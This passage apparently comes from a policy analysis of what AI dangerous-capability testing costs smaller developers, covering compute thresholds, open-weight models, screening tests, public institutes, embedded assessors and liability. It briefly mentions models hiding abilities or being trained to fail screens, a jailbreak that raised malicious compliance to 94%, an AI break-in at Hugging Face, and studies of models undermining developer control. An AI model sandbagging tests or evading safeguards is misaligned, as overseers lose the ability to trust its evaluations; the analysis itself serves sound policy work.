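At the 5% limit, the in-house tests therefore become prohibitive for developers with less than about $6.5 million in revenue, and the full package for those with less than about $50 million. Both thresholds are far below the $500 million line in California, New York and Illinois. At $500 million, the full package for one model would cost 0.5% of revenue. To reach 5%, testing would have to cost $25 million a year, nearly ten times the cost estimated here. That could happen if a developer had to build many new tests itself or pay for several large trials.

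Revenue can also understate what a well-funded company can afford. For the developer in the previous section with $50 million in revenue and a $417 million training run, the full package would cost 5% of revenue but only 0.6% of what it spent on the model. At the same price of computing, any model above the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs at least $139 million to train, so the full package would add less than 2% to the training cost. If computing became ten times cheaper and the tests did not, the package would add up to 18%.

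The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so evaluation would cost more relative to training. Training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. The full package would add 18% to that, and the in-house tests would add 2%. The European Commission, citing a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Both percentages would be lower under that estimate.

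The start-up that adapts an open-weight model could reduce its costs by testing only what its changes might have affected. If that took two months of staff time and $5,000 of computing, it would cost $55,000, or 5.5% of revenue. This limited testing would be reasonable for a start-up that teaches a model to write invoices, but much harder to justify for one that trains a model on virology data, because that training could create the ability that the larger tests are meant to detect.

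## Do lighter duties for smaller developers leave dangerous gaps?

Lighter duties do leave gaps, but the largest at present involves large companies, whose models can fall below the computing thresholds. Anthropic, which earns billions of dollars a year, trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than California's threshold, which New York and Illinois have copied. Exemptions for small developers matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, and for specialised models in fields such as biology. It is uncertain how much harm the gaps allow, because larger companies usually reach a new capability first and some exempt developers test their models anyway.

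### The case against exemptions

Critics of exemptions can argue from three premises:

- Some exempt developers are able to release models with dangerous capabilities.
- If the law does not require tests, nobody will test those models properly before release.
- The harm a model can do does not shrink with its developer's sales.

If all three are true, an exemption saves a small company the cost of some tests but leaves everyone else exposed to a danger that those tests could have revealed. The argument also assumes that somebody would act on the results. As in the earlier formula for the value of a test, and leaving aside false alarms, the tests must cost less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the model is dangerous and by the chance that the tests lead somebody to prevent the harm.

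The in-house tests priced in the previous section cost $326,000. If 2% of exempt models are dangerous and tests prevent the harm half the time, testing is worth its cost only if a dangerous model would cause more than about $33 million in harm. A model that helps strangers break into computer networks could do that much damage, but one that sorts invoices could hardly do so.

Voluntary testing may have little effect on this calculation. If half of exempt developers would test anyway, a legal duty prevents half as much harm but also adds half as much cost. The duty becomes less cost-effective only if the developers who test voluntarily are those with the riskiest models, because it then adds testing only for models that are less likely to be dangerous.

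### Capable models below the compute threshold

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much the best models need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They include some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure covers reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

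Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on it had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers.

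These gaps apply to large developers. A developer can be small in compute, revenue or staff without being small in the other two, and California's law treats each kind of smallness differently. The last company in the table is hypothetical.

| Developer | Compute for the model | Yearly revenue | Staff | What California requires for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for most of its 2026 models | Under 10²⁶ | Billions of dollars | Thousands | No report |
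| The smaller company in the earlier comparison | 3 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | 100 | Basic information and incident reports |
| A very profitable company with few employees | 3 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | 40 | The full set of duties |

Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models whether or not the law requires them, so the public has lost little so far. But the disclosure also matters for small companies, because it means a frontier model can cost less than people assumed. At the $2 an hour per chip used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost $139 million and 3 × 10²⁵ cost $42 million. A start-up with rich investors could afford the $42 million.

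However, a start-up that spent $42 million would probably not match Claude. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer would need more compute for the same result. A developer must also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, which the cost of the final training run does not include.

### How fast does the price of a capability fall?

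Better training methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then described each model's capability C as

C = k × log F + b

where F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

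e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain because k differed between the three families of Meta models. One family implied a factor of 4 a year and another a factor of 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table applies three of these rates to a capability that costs $139 million today and holds the price of computing constant.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
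|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $35 million | $8.7 million |
| 6 times | $23 million | $3.9 million |
| 20 times | $7 million | $350,000 |

A model capable enough to help someone cause a disaster remains dangerous when better models appear, unless people have improved their defences in the meantime. A small company's model can therefore be dangerous even if it lags behind the leaders' models. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models every year.

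The investor David Sacks has raised the opposite concern, that a low threshold would burden too many companies. A draft federal bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A common defence of exemptions is that few small firms can train a model near the frontier. If Sacks is right, that defence will become out of date, because many companies will eventually train with 10²⁵ operations and have models as capable as today's best.

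### How far behind are open-weight models?

A small developer can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model. The resulting model can be more dangerous when open-weight models are closer in capability to closed ones, which companies run on their own computers.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when a company published the weights of a model with the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 175 days for Amazon's Ergo and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2026.

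Other estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI compares models on an index of general capability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Four leading open-weight releases | 2–6 months |
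| Epoch AI | Capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks, because developers can tune a model to public tests and the answers can end up in its training data. But these estimates are averages over many skills, and a model can be far behind overall but close to the best at one dangerous task. All the estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true frontier is further ahead.

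Open-weight developers can be large. Amazon and Meta are among the largest companies in the world, and developing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, is well beyond the means of a typical start-up. Lighter duties for small companies leave a gap later, when one of them adapts such a model.

### Adapted and specialised models

The start-up in the previous section spent $200,000 on computing to adapt an open-weight model. That buys about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seventieth of the AI Act's threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The start-up would use far less than that.

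Lighter duties make sense for most adaptations of an existing model, since the original developer has already tested it. But if a company removes the model's safeguards or trains it on dangerous material, the original tests don't cover the changed model.

Specialised biology models need much less compute than general ones. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual rule of thumb gives

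6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fifth of the EU's threshold and a forty-fifth of California's. The AI Act's duties might not apply even above the threshold, because it is doubtful that a model confined to DNA counts as general-purpose.

Low compute does not make such a model dangerous, and biologists use Evo 2 for ordinary research, such as predicting which mutations cause disease. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, a precaution that no compute threshold required. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

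### Newsom's veto

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that its strict standards could hold back useful innovation.

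The point about small models has held up well. Anthropic's figures show that compute is a poor guide to capability, and biology models show that a general threshold can miss a whole field. But this does not justify leaving large models untested. If dangerous models can be of any size, the natural remedy is to extend the law to cover risky small ones too.

Newsom preferred to regulate models by how people use them. That can work for a system that screens job applicants or controls a power station, but it works badly for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot know in advance who will download it and a person planning a crime will not disclose a high-risk use.

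Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small specialised models also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 is easier to defend as a first step, because it requires much less of the companies it covers and the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might need rules later.

### Do exempt developers skip the tests?

A company can test its models without a legal duty to do so, and the start-up Moonshot is an example. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

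Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

This is good evidence that companies sometimes test without a legal duty. Moonshot ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, trained a second version for comparison, accepted a less capable product and published the numbers. But the released model still solved 81% of the tasks, more than twice the 33.3% solved by its predecessor, Kimi K3, and no regulator had to agree that this was acceptable. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so the fall from 90.5% to 81% offers little protection.

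A company's size seems to be a weak guide to whether it tests for dangerous capabilities. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four were Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Meta earned far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it could easily have afforded the tests. The index covered only well-known companies, so it provides no evidence about a start-up with ten employees. It is also more than a year old, and some of these companies have changed their practices since.

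In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. The result shows that a company can release a capable model with a weakness that routine testing would reveal, although it doesn't show which tests DeepSeek ran before release.

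Independent researchers also find dangers that developers have not reported. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Such tests are valuable, but outsiders usually get an open-weight model only when everyone else does. If they find a serious danger, the developer can correct the next version but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

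### Does harm stay in proportion to sales?

For most chemicals, the amount sold roughly limits the harm. A company that sells 5 tonnes of a dye would have to make and sell another 5 tonnes to double the number of people the dye could injure, and that would put the company in REACH's next tonnage band.

A published AI model has no such limit. Once the developer uploads one copy, a thousand people can download it as easily as one, even if the developer earns nothing. Large models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it. A model with 3 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 1.5 terabytes and fits on 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together, those chips rent for $38 an hour at the price used earlier.

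The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some chemicals are so potent that a small amount does widespread damage. If a substance harms fish at five billionths of a gram per litre, one kilogram is enough to contaminate 200 billion litres of water to that level.

Persistent chemicals also break the link, because the amount in the environment depends on past sales as well as current ones. If companies release q tonnes a year and a fraction d of the stock breaks down each year, the stock eventually settles at

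q ÷ d

When companies release 5 tonnes of a substance a year, the amount in the environment settles at 10 tonnes if half of it breaks down each year and at 500 tonnes if only 1% does. The slower-degrading substance would take centuries to get close to 500 tonnes, but it would reach about 200 tonnes after 50 years. The amount can never exceed the total that companies have released, whereas the number of copies of a model has no comparable limit.

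Some AI models are more like ordinary chemicals, in that their risk depends partly on how widely they are sold. A company that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access to it can limit the number of users, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A hosted model with 200 business customers therefore gives far fewer people a chance to misuse it than a model whose weights are published. Sales are still only a rough guide to risk, because a single customer can do a lot of damage, and a thief who steals the weights can publish them.

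Regardless of sales, a release also adds little danger when criminals can already download an equally capable model elsewhere. On Moonshot's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro was slightly worse at exploiting flaws than DeepSeek's model, so its release probably helped attackers less than you would expect from its score of 81%. By the same reasoning, the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability does the most harm, and testing before release is most useful for that model.

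### When a larger developer has tested first

Defenders of lighter duties can point out that small companies are rarely the first to reach a new capability. By the time an exempt developer reaches a given level, a larger one has usually had a model at that level for months and has tested it. If the larger developer publishes its results, which California's law requires in summary form, it gives everyone else a warning. Software companies can then fix flaws, and governments can prepare, before smaller developers catch up.

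The larger developer's results also change the value of testing the smaller developer's model. Suppose the larger developer's model is harmless, and this lowers the probability that a similar exempt model is dangerous from 2% to 0.2%. The harm at stake must then exceed $326 million, instead of $33 million, to justify the same in-house tests. If the larger developer's model is dangerous, a similar exempt model probably is too, and the smaller developer could spend money on safeguards without waiting for another test.

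This reply is strong where capabilities are general and models resemble each other, but weaker for a specialised biology model, because there may be no larger model of the same kind to learn from. It also assumes that somebody acts on the warning. A large company that finds a dangerous skill in a hosted model can block suspicious requests and close accounts. Those measures don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model with the same skill six months later. Its developer would have to remove the skill or withhold the weights, and the state laws don't require an exempt developer to do either.

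### The evidence from novices in a laboratory

If AI models barely help people do harm, even a large gap in testing is not very dangerous. The best experimental support for the premise that they barely help comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial with 153 novices mentioned in the previous section. The trial tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience carry out work similar to the steps for making a virus.

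The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

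| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the main result, shown in the first row, four people with AI succeeded and five without it. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the difference in the third was statistically significant. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

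The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and users, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

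The study's design also limits what we can infer from it about real attacks. The tasks were separate and some were simplified, which made them easier than a complete project, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But a determined person might use AI more skilfully than these volunteers, who had four hours of training. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

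Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and programming tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI came close to or beat experts on several of the tests, although AI made no clear difference on a test that required long answers about viruses. The two studies are compatible if the hard part of laboratory work is manual skill, which a chatbot teaches poorly. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

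For exemptions, the age of the models tested matters as much as the size of the effect. The trial used the best models of mid-2025. If open-weight developers lag by four to ten months, they would have matched those models between late 2025 and mid-2026. The result therefore offers some reassurance about the models that exempt developers could release or adapt up to then, but very little about the more capable ones they can start from now.

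## Can smaller developers supply the same evidence at a lower price?

Small developers could supply most of the evidence for far less money if every model took a cheap test and only those with worrying results went on to expensive tests. In the example below, this approach costs about a fifth as much as fully testing every model and finds 90% as many dangerous models. Public funding and shared tests could lower small developers' costs further. Making developers pay for harm afterwards is a poor substitute for testing, because a small company can't pay for a large disaster.

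### Public testing

A government can pay for tests and run them itself, so the developer's main expense is staff time. Before release, the developer gives a public institute access to its model, the institute looks for dangerous capabilities, and the developer can fix problems.

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) says the testing took two years and covered areas such as hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour. Two years of funding at the current rate, divided by 30 models, is £4.4 million per model. The tests themselves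 cost less than that because the funding also pays for research. But at about 15 models a year, the institute could not take on hundreds of small developers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with weakened safeguards so testers can see what the models can do. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings, which a small developer could not do alone at any price. Government testing can therefore produce evidence that is better as well as cheaper.

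Both institutes work mainly with large companies. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, and its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has recently worked with Microsoft and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These arrangements are voluntary, and a small developer has no right to a test. CAISI can examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but only after release.

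Testing the most capable models first makes sense if places are scarce, but an unusual model from a small company, such as one trained on virology data, may then never reach the front of the queue. Free tests for everyone would make the queue longer, and a start-up may not be able to delay a release for months. The institutes therefore need a way to identify the few small developers whose models should be tested.

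### Evidence from a similar model

Chemical companies can avoid some tests by using read-across, in which they submit an existing study of a similar substance and explain why the two substances should have the same effects. If ECHA accepts the argument, the company saves the cost of a new study, such as the €97,000 screening test for reproductive harm.

Chemicals with similar structures can have different effects. Hexane and heptane are solvents whose molecules differ by one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Hexane can cause lasting nerve damage because the body converts it into a toxic product, while heptane is much less harmful to nerves. A company that knew only the structures could easily misjudge one solvent's toxicity from the other's.

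ECHA's reports on its dossier checks have repeatedly listed weak read-across among the most common failings. Companies often pointed to similar structures without showing that the body would absorb and break down both substances in the same way. In 2015, ECHA published a framework explaining how its staff judge such arguments. The European Commission also noted that many early dossiers broke the rules, including more basic ones on the identity of the substance.

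The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets an AI developer do less testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has had a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on cheap, up-to-date tests for that risk, and the developer must have no reason to expect new dangers. This is stricter than read-across based on structure alone, because the developer has to run some tests on the new model.

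The provision is most useful to a company that releases a series of models and can compare each with the last. A start-up may have no earlier model, and it can't inspect a competitor's closed one. It may not be able to read the competitor's assessment either. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must publish summaries of their safety reports only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

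A start-up that adapts a fully assessed open-weight model is in a better position, because it can test the original and adapted versions side by side. If the adapted version scored higher on virology questions, for example, the start-up could not use the exemption for biological risk. An equal score would be reassuring only if the start-up had seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities.

Regulators also have to check these claims. ECHA had received more than 54,000 dossiers by April 2016, so it could examine only a small share closely. The EU's AI Office has a much easier task for now. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimated that about 33 models exceeded the AI Act's compute threshold, although the code's drafters had meant its safety chapter for 5 to 15 companies. The AI Office could check every claim of similarity among 33 models, but probably not among 1,000.

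### A cheap test first

A law could require a cheap screening test of every model above a low compute threshold and expensive tests only of models that show warning signs. The EU already treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the same threshold would cover many models too small for the current evaluation duties. Warning signs could include high scores on dangerous tasks, training data about pathogens or hacking, or the removal of safeguards.

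Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year above this threshold and 20 of them are dangerous. The screen consists of the question sets priced earlier, at $26,000 a model. It flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Flagged models then go through agent tasks and expert red-teaming, which cost $300,000 and detect 90% of the dangerous models that reach them. The average cost per model is

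c₁ + [p × s₁ + (1 − p) × f₁] × c₂

where

- c₁ is the cost of the screen and c₂ the cost of the full tests
- p is the share of models that are dangerous
- s₁ is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags
- f₁ is the share of harmless models that it flags

This gives

$26,000 + (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) × $300,000 = $60,800

The table compares this with giving every model the full tests, and with a worse screen that flags only 60% of the dangerous models.

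| | Full tests for all | Good screen first | Poor screen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that get the full tests | 1,000 | 116 | 110 |
| Total cost | $300 million | $60.8 million | $59 million |
| Dangerous models found, on average | 18 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Dangerous models missed, on average | 2 | 3.8 | 9.2 |

Compared with full tests for every model, the good screen saves $239 million but misses 1.8 more dangerous models, a saving of about $133 million per extra miss. Full tests for every model would be worth the extra money only if finding a dangerous model prevented more than about $133 million in harm. With the poor screen, the saving falls to about $33 million per extra miss, so full tests for every model are much easier to justify.

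These figures assume that errors in the two stages are unrelated. If a model that hides its abilities can get past both the question sets and the red-teamers, full tests would have missed it too, so screening loses less than the table suggests.

A cheap screen may well be a poor one. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Regulators can partly compensate by flagging models on weaker signs of danger. Suppose the screen then catches 98% of the dangerous models but also flags 30% of the harmless ones. The total cost roughly doubles to $120 million, and the tests find 17.6 dangerous models instead of 16.2. Each additional discovery costs about $41 million,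 still far less than the $133 million per additional discovery of going from the good screen to full tests for all.

Developers could also cheat by training a model on the screening questions or teaching it to answer them badly. A public institute could prevent some of this by keeping the questions secret and running the screen itself.

Screening is cheap on average but leaves some companies with large bills. In the original example, 98 developers of harmless models would each pay $300,000 for a full test because of a false alarm. For the start-up with $1 million in revenue, that is 30% of a year's revenue. Paying for the full tests of all 116 flagged models with public funds would cost $34.8 million a year, and the start-up would then pay only for the $26,000 screen.

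### Sharing tests and results

Building a test costs much more than copying one, so developers can save money by sharing them. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models. A small developer that uses Inspect doesn't have to write its own software for this.

Question sets are harder to share because they may leak into training data, and detailed questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. A trusted institute can keep such questions on its own computers and run them for developers. Developers then learn their scores but not the questions, and pay only for the computing.

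When developers share tests, any weaknesses in those tests also affect all of their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests. A law requiring everyone to use the same tests would give developers a strong reason to tailor their models to those tests. This is less of a problem for tests of well-understood skills, such as finding software flaws.

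Chemical companies share results as well as methods. By the first registration deadline, they had submitted 27,418 dossiers for 5,346 substances, according to the European Commission, or about five companies per substance. Joint registration let companies with the same substance split the cost of one set of studies, but AI developers that train their own models can't rely on each other's results this way.

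Open-weight models are the main exception. If 200 companies adapt the same model and split the cost of a $2.6 million package of tests on the original, each would pay about $13,000. Lawmakers could require the original developer to share its test results at a fair price or, if it has none, require the companies adapting the model to pay for joint tests. Each company would still have to test its own changes. Two problems from REACH could recur: early registrants often charged small latecomers too much for letters of access, and some groups of registrants struggled to find a leader.

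Developers could also share data from people who did not use AI. A 150-person laboratory trial that reused an earlier trial's results for the half who work without AI would save about $240,000 of the $980,000 estimated earlier. But the comparison would be less reliable, because the later volunteers might differ from the earlier ones and better instructions might be available online by then.

Commercial secrecy limits how much companies will share. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include small ones, so the evidence that would help them most may be the least likely to reach them. Sharing methods and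 final results is therefore more realistic than sharing full records of how a model was built and tested.

### Assessors inside the company

Large developers have started to let outside assessors work on their premises. In September 2026, six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic let in a six-member METR team whose conclusions it cannot veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace and can require some redactions.

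Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, four times the yearly revenue of the mid-sized developer in the earlier example. Anthropic itself pays for the work but says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

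OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. If each person costs $300,000 a year, their time would cost about $600,000. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no fee, and OpenAI provides the computing, devices and workspace.

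OpenAI keeps considerable control over what these assessors see and publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

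A start-up with ten employees could hardly host six assessors for four months, even if someone else paid them. It would need a secure place for them to work, and its few engineers would spend much of their time answering questions. Remote testing of the finished model would be much easier, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it can miss dangers that arise earlier. Such testing could not have caught the problems behind the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because they arose long before release.

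How much a remote test misses depends on what the small developer does. A start-up that briefly adapts an open-weight model and uses it to write invoices has little hidden training or internal use for assessors to examine. The company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model on 3 × 10²⁶ operations may have the same internal risks as a much larger developer, so assessors need to examine it more closely.

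As an option in between, a travelling team of two assessors could spend two weeks with each company, inspecting its training records and running tests on its computers. Their time would cost about $25,000 per company, and one team could visit around 24 companies a year. They would learn less than an embedded team and would see only how the company behaved during the visit.

Travelling assessors might be more independent than those at a large laboratory, since no single small client would provide much of their income. But small developers that choose and pay their own assessors have a reason to pick lenient ones. A public body could avoid this by assigning assessors and paying them from a common fund. It would also need enough competent assessors. Anthropic stresses evaluators' expertise, as does Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, quoted by EconoTimes, and large developers can outbid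 most others for people who have it.

### Fees that rise with revenue

Governments could pay for public testing by charging developers a percentage of their revenue. A 0.1% fee would cost the $5 billion laboratory $5 million a year, the $50 million developer $50,000 and the $1 million start-up $1,000. All three would have to provide the same evidence for similar models. To raise the $34.8 million for the full tests in the screening example, governments would have to charge companies with a combined revenue of $34.8 billion, equivalent to about seven $5 billion laboratories.

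Some regulators already charge small companies less. ECHA reduces its fees for them, and the US Food and Drug Administration waives the application fee for a small company's first new drug. In both cases, the company must still pay for its own studies, which usually cost far more than the fee. A revenue-based fee would help small AI developers much more if it covered the tests themselves.

Large developers can object that they would be subsidising their competitors after paying for their own evaluations. But they would also benefit from the testing, because a disaster caused by a small company's model could damage trust in the whole industry and lead to stricter rules for everyone. The fund would also depend on a few large payers, which might use that position to demand lenient treatment, although fixing the rate in law would make this harder. Fees based on revenue would raise nothing from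 an open-weight developer with no revenue, even if its model needed the most expensive tests.

### Paying for harm instead of testing

Lawmakers could drop the evidence duty and make developers pay for any harm their models cause. In theory, a developer would then run any test that it expected to reduce damages by more than the test cost, and regulators would not have to decide which tests were worthwhile.

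This does not work for companies that can't pay. Suppose a start-up's model has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and $326,000 of tests would prevent the harm half the time. The tests prevent an expected $1 million of harm, so they are well worth doing. But if the start-up has only $1 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the tests reduce its own expected loss by just

0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million = $10,000

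The start-up will not spend $326,000 on tests to save $10,000. It would need at least $32.6 million in assets for the tests to pay for themselves. Liability therefore gives the small companies that an exemption would cover the weakest incentive to test. Courts may also struggle to link an attack to a particular model, especially when the attacker used several.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person who publishes a dangerous open-weight model as a hobby could therefore escape these rules.

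Compulsory insurance would give small developers a stronger reason to test. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $100 million would have to charge at least $2 million without the tests and $1 million with them. The start-up would save more by testing than the tests cost. But it would then pay about $1.3 million for insurance and testing, more than its yearly revenue, so it would close unless investors were willing to cover the loss.

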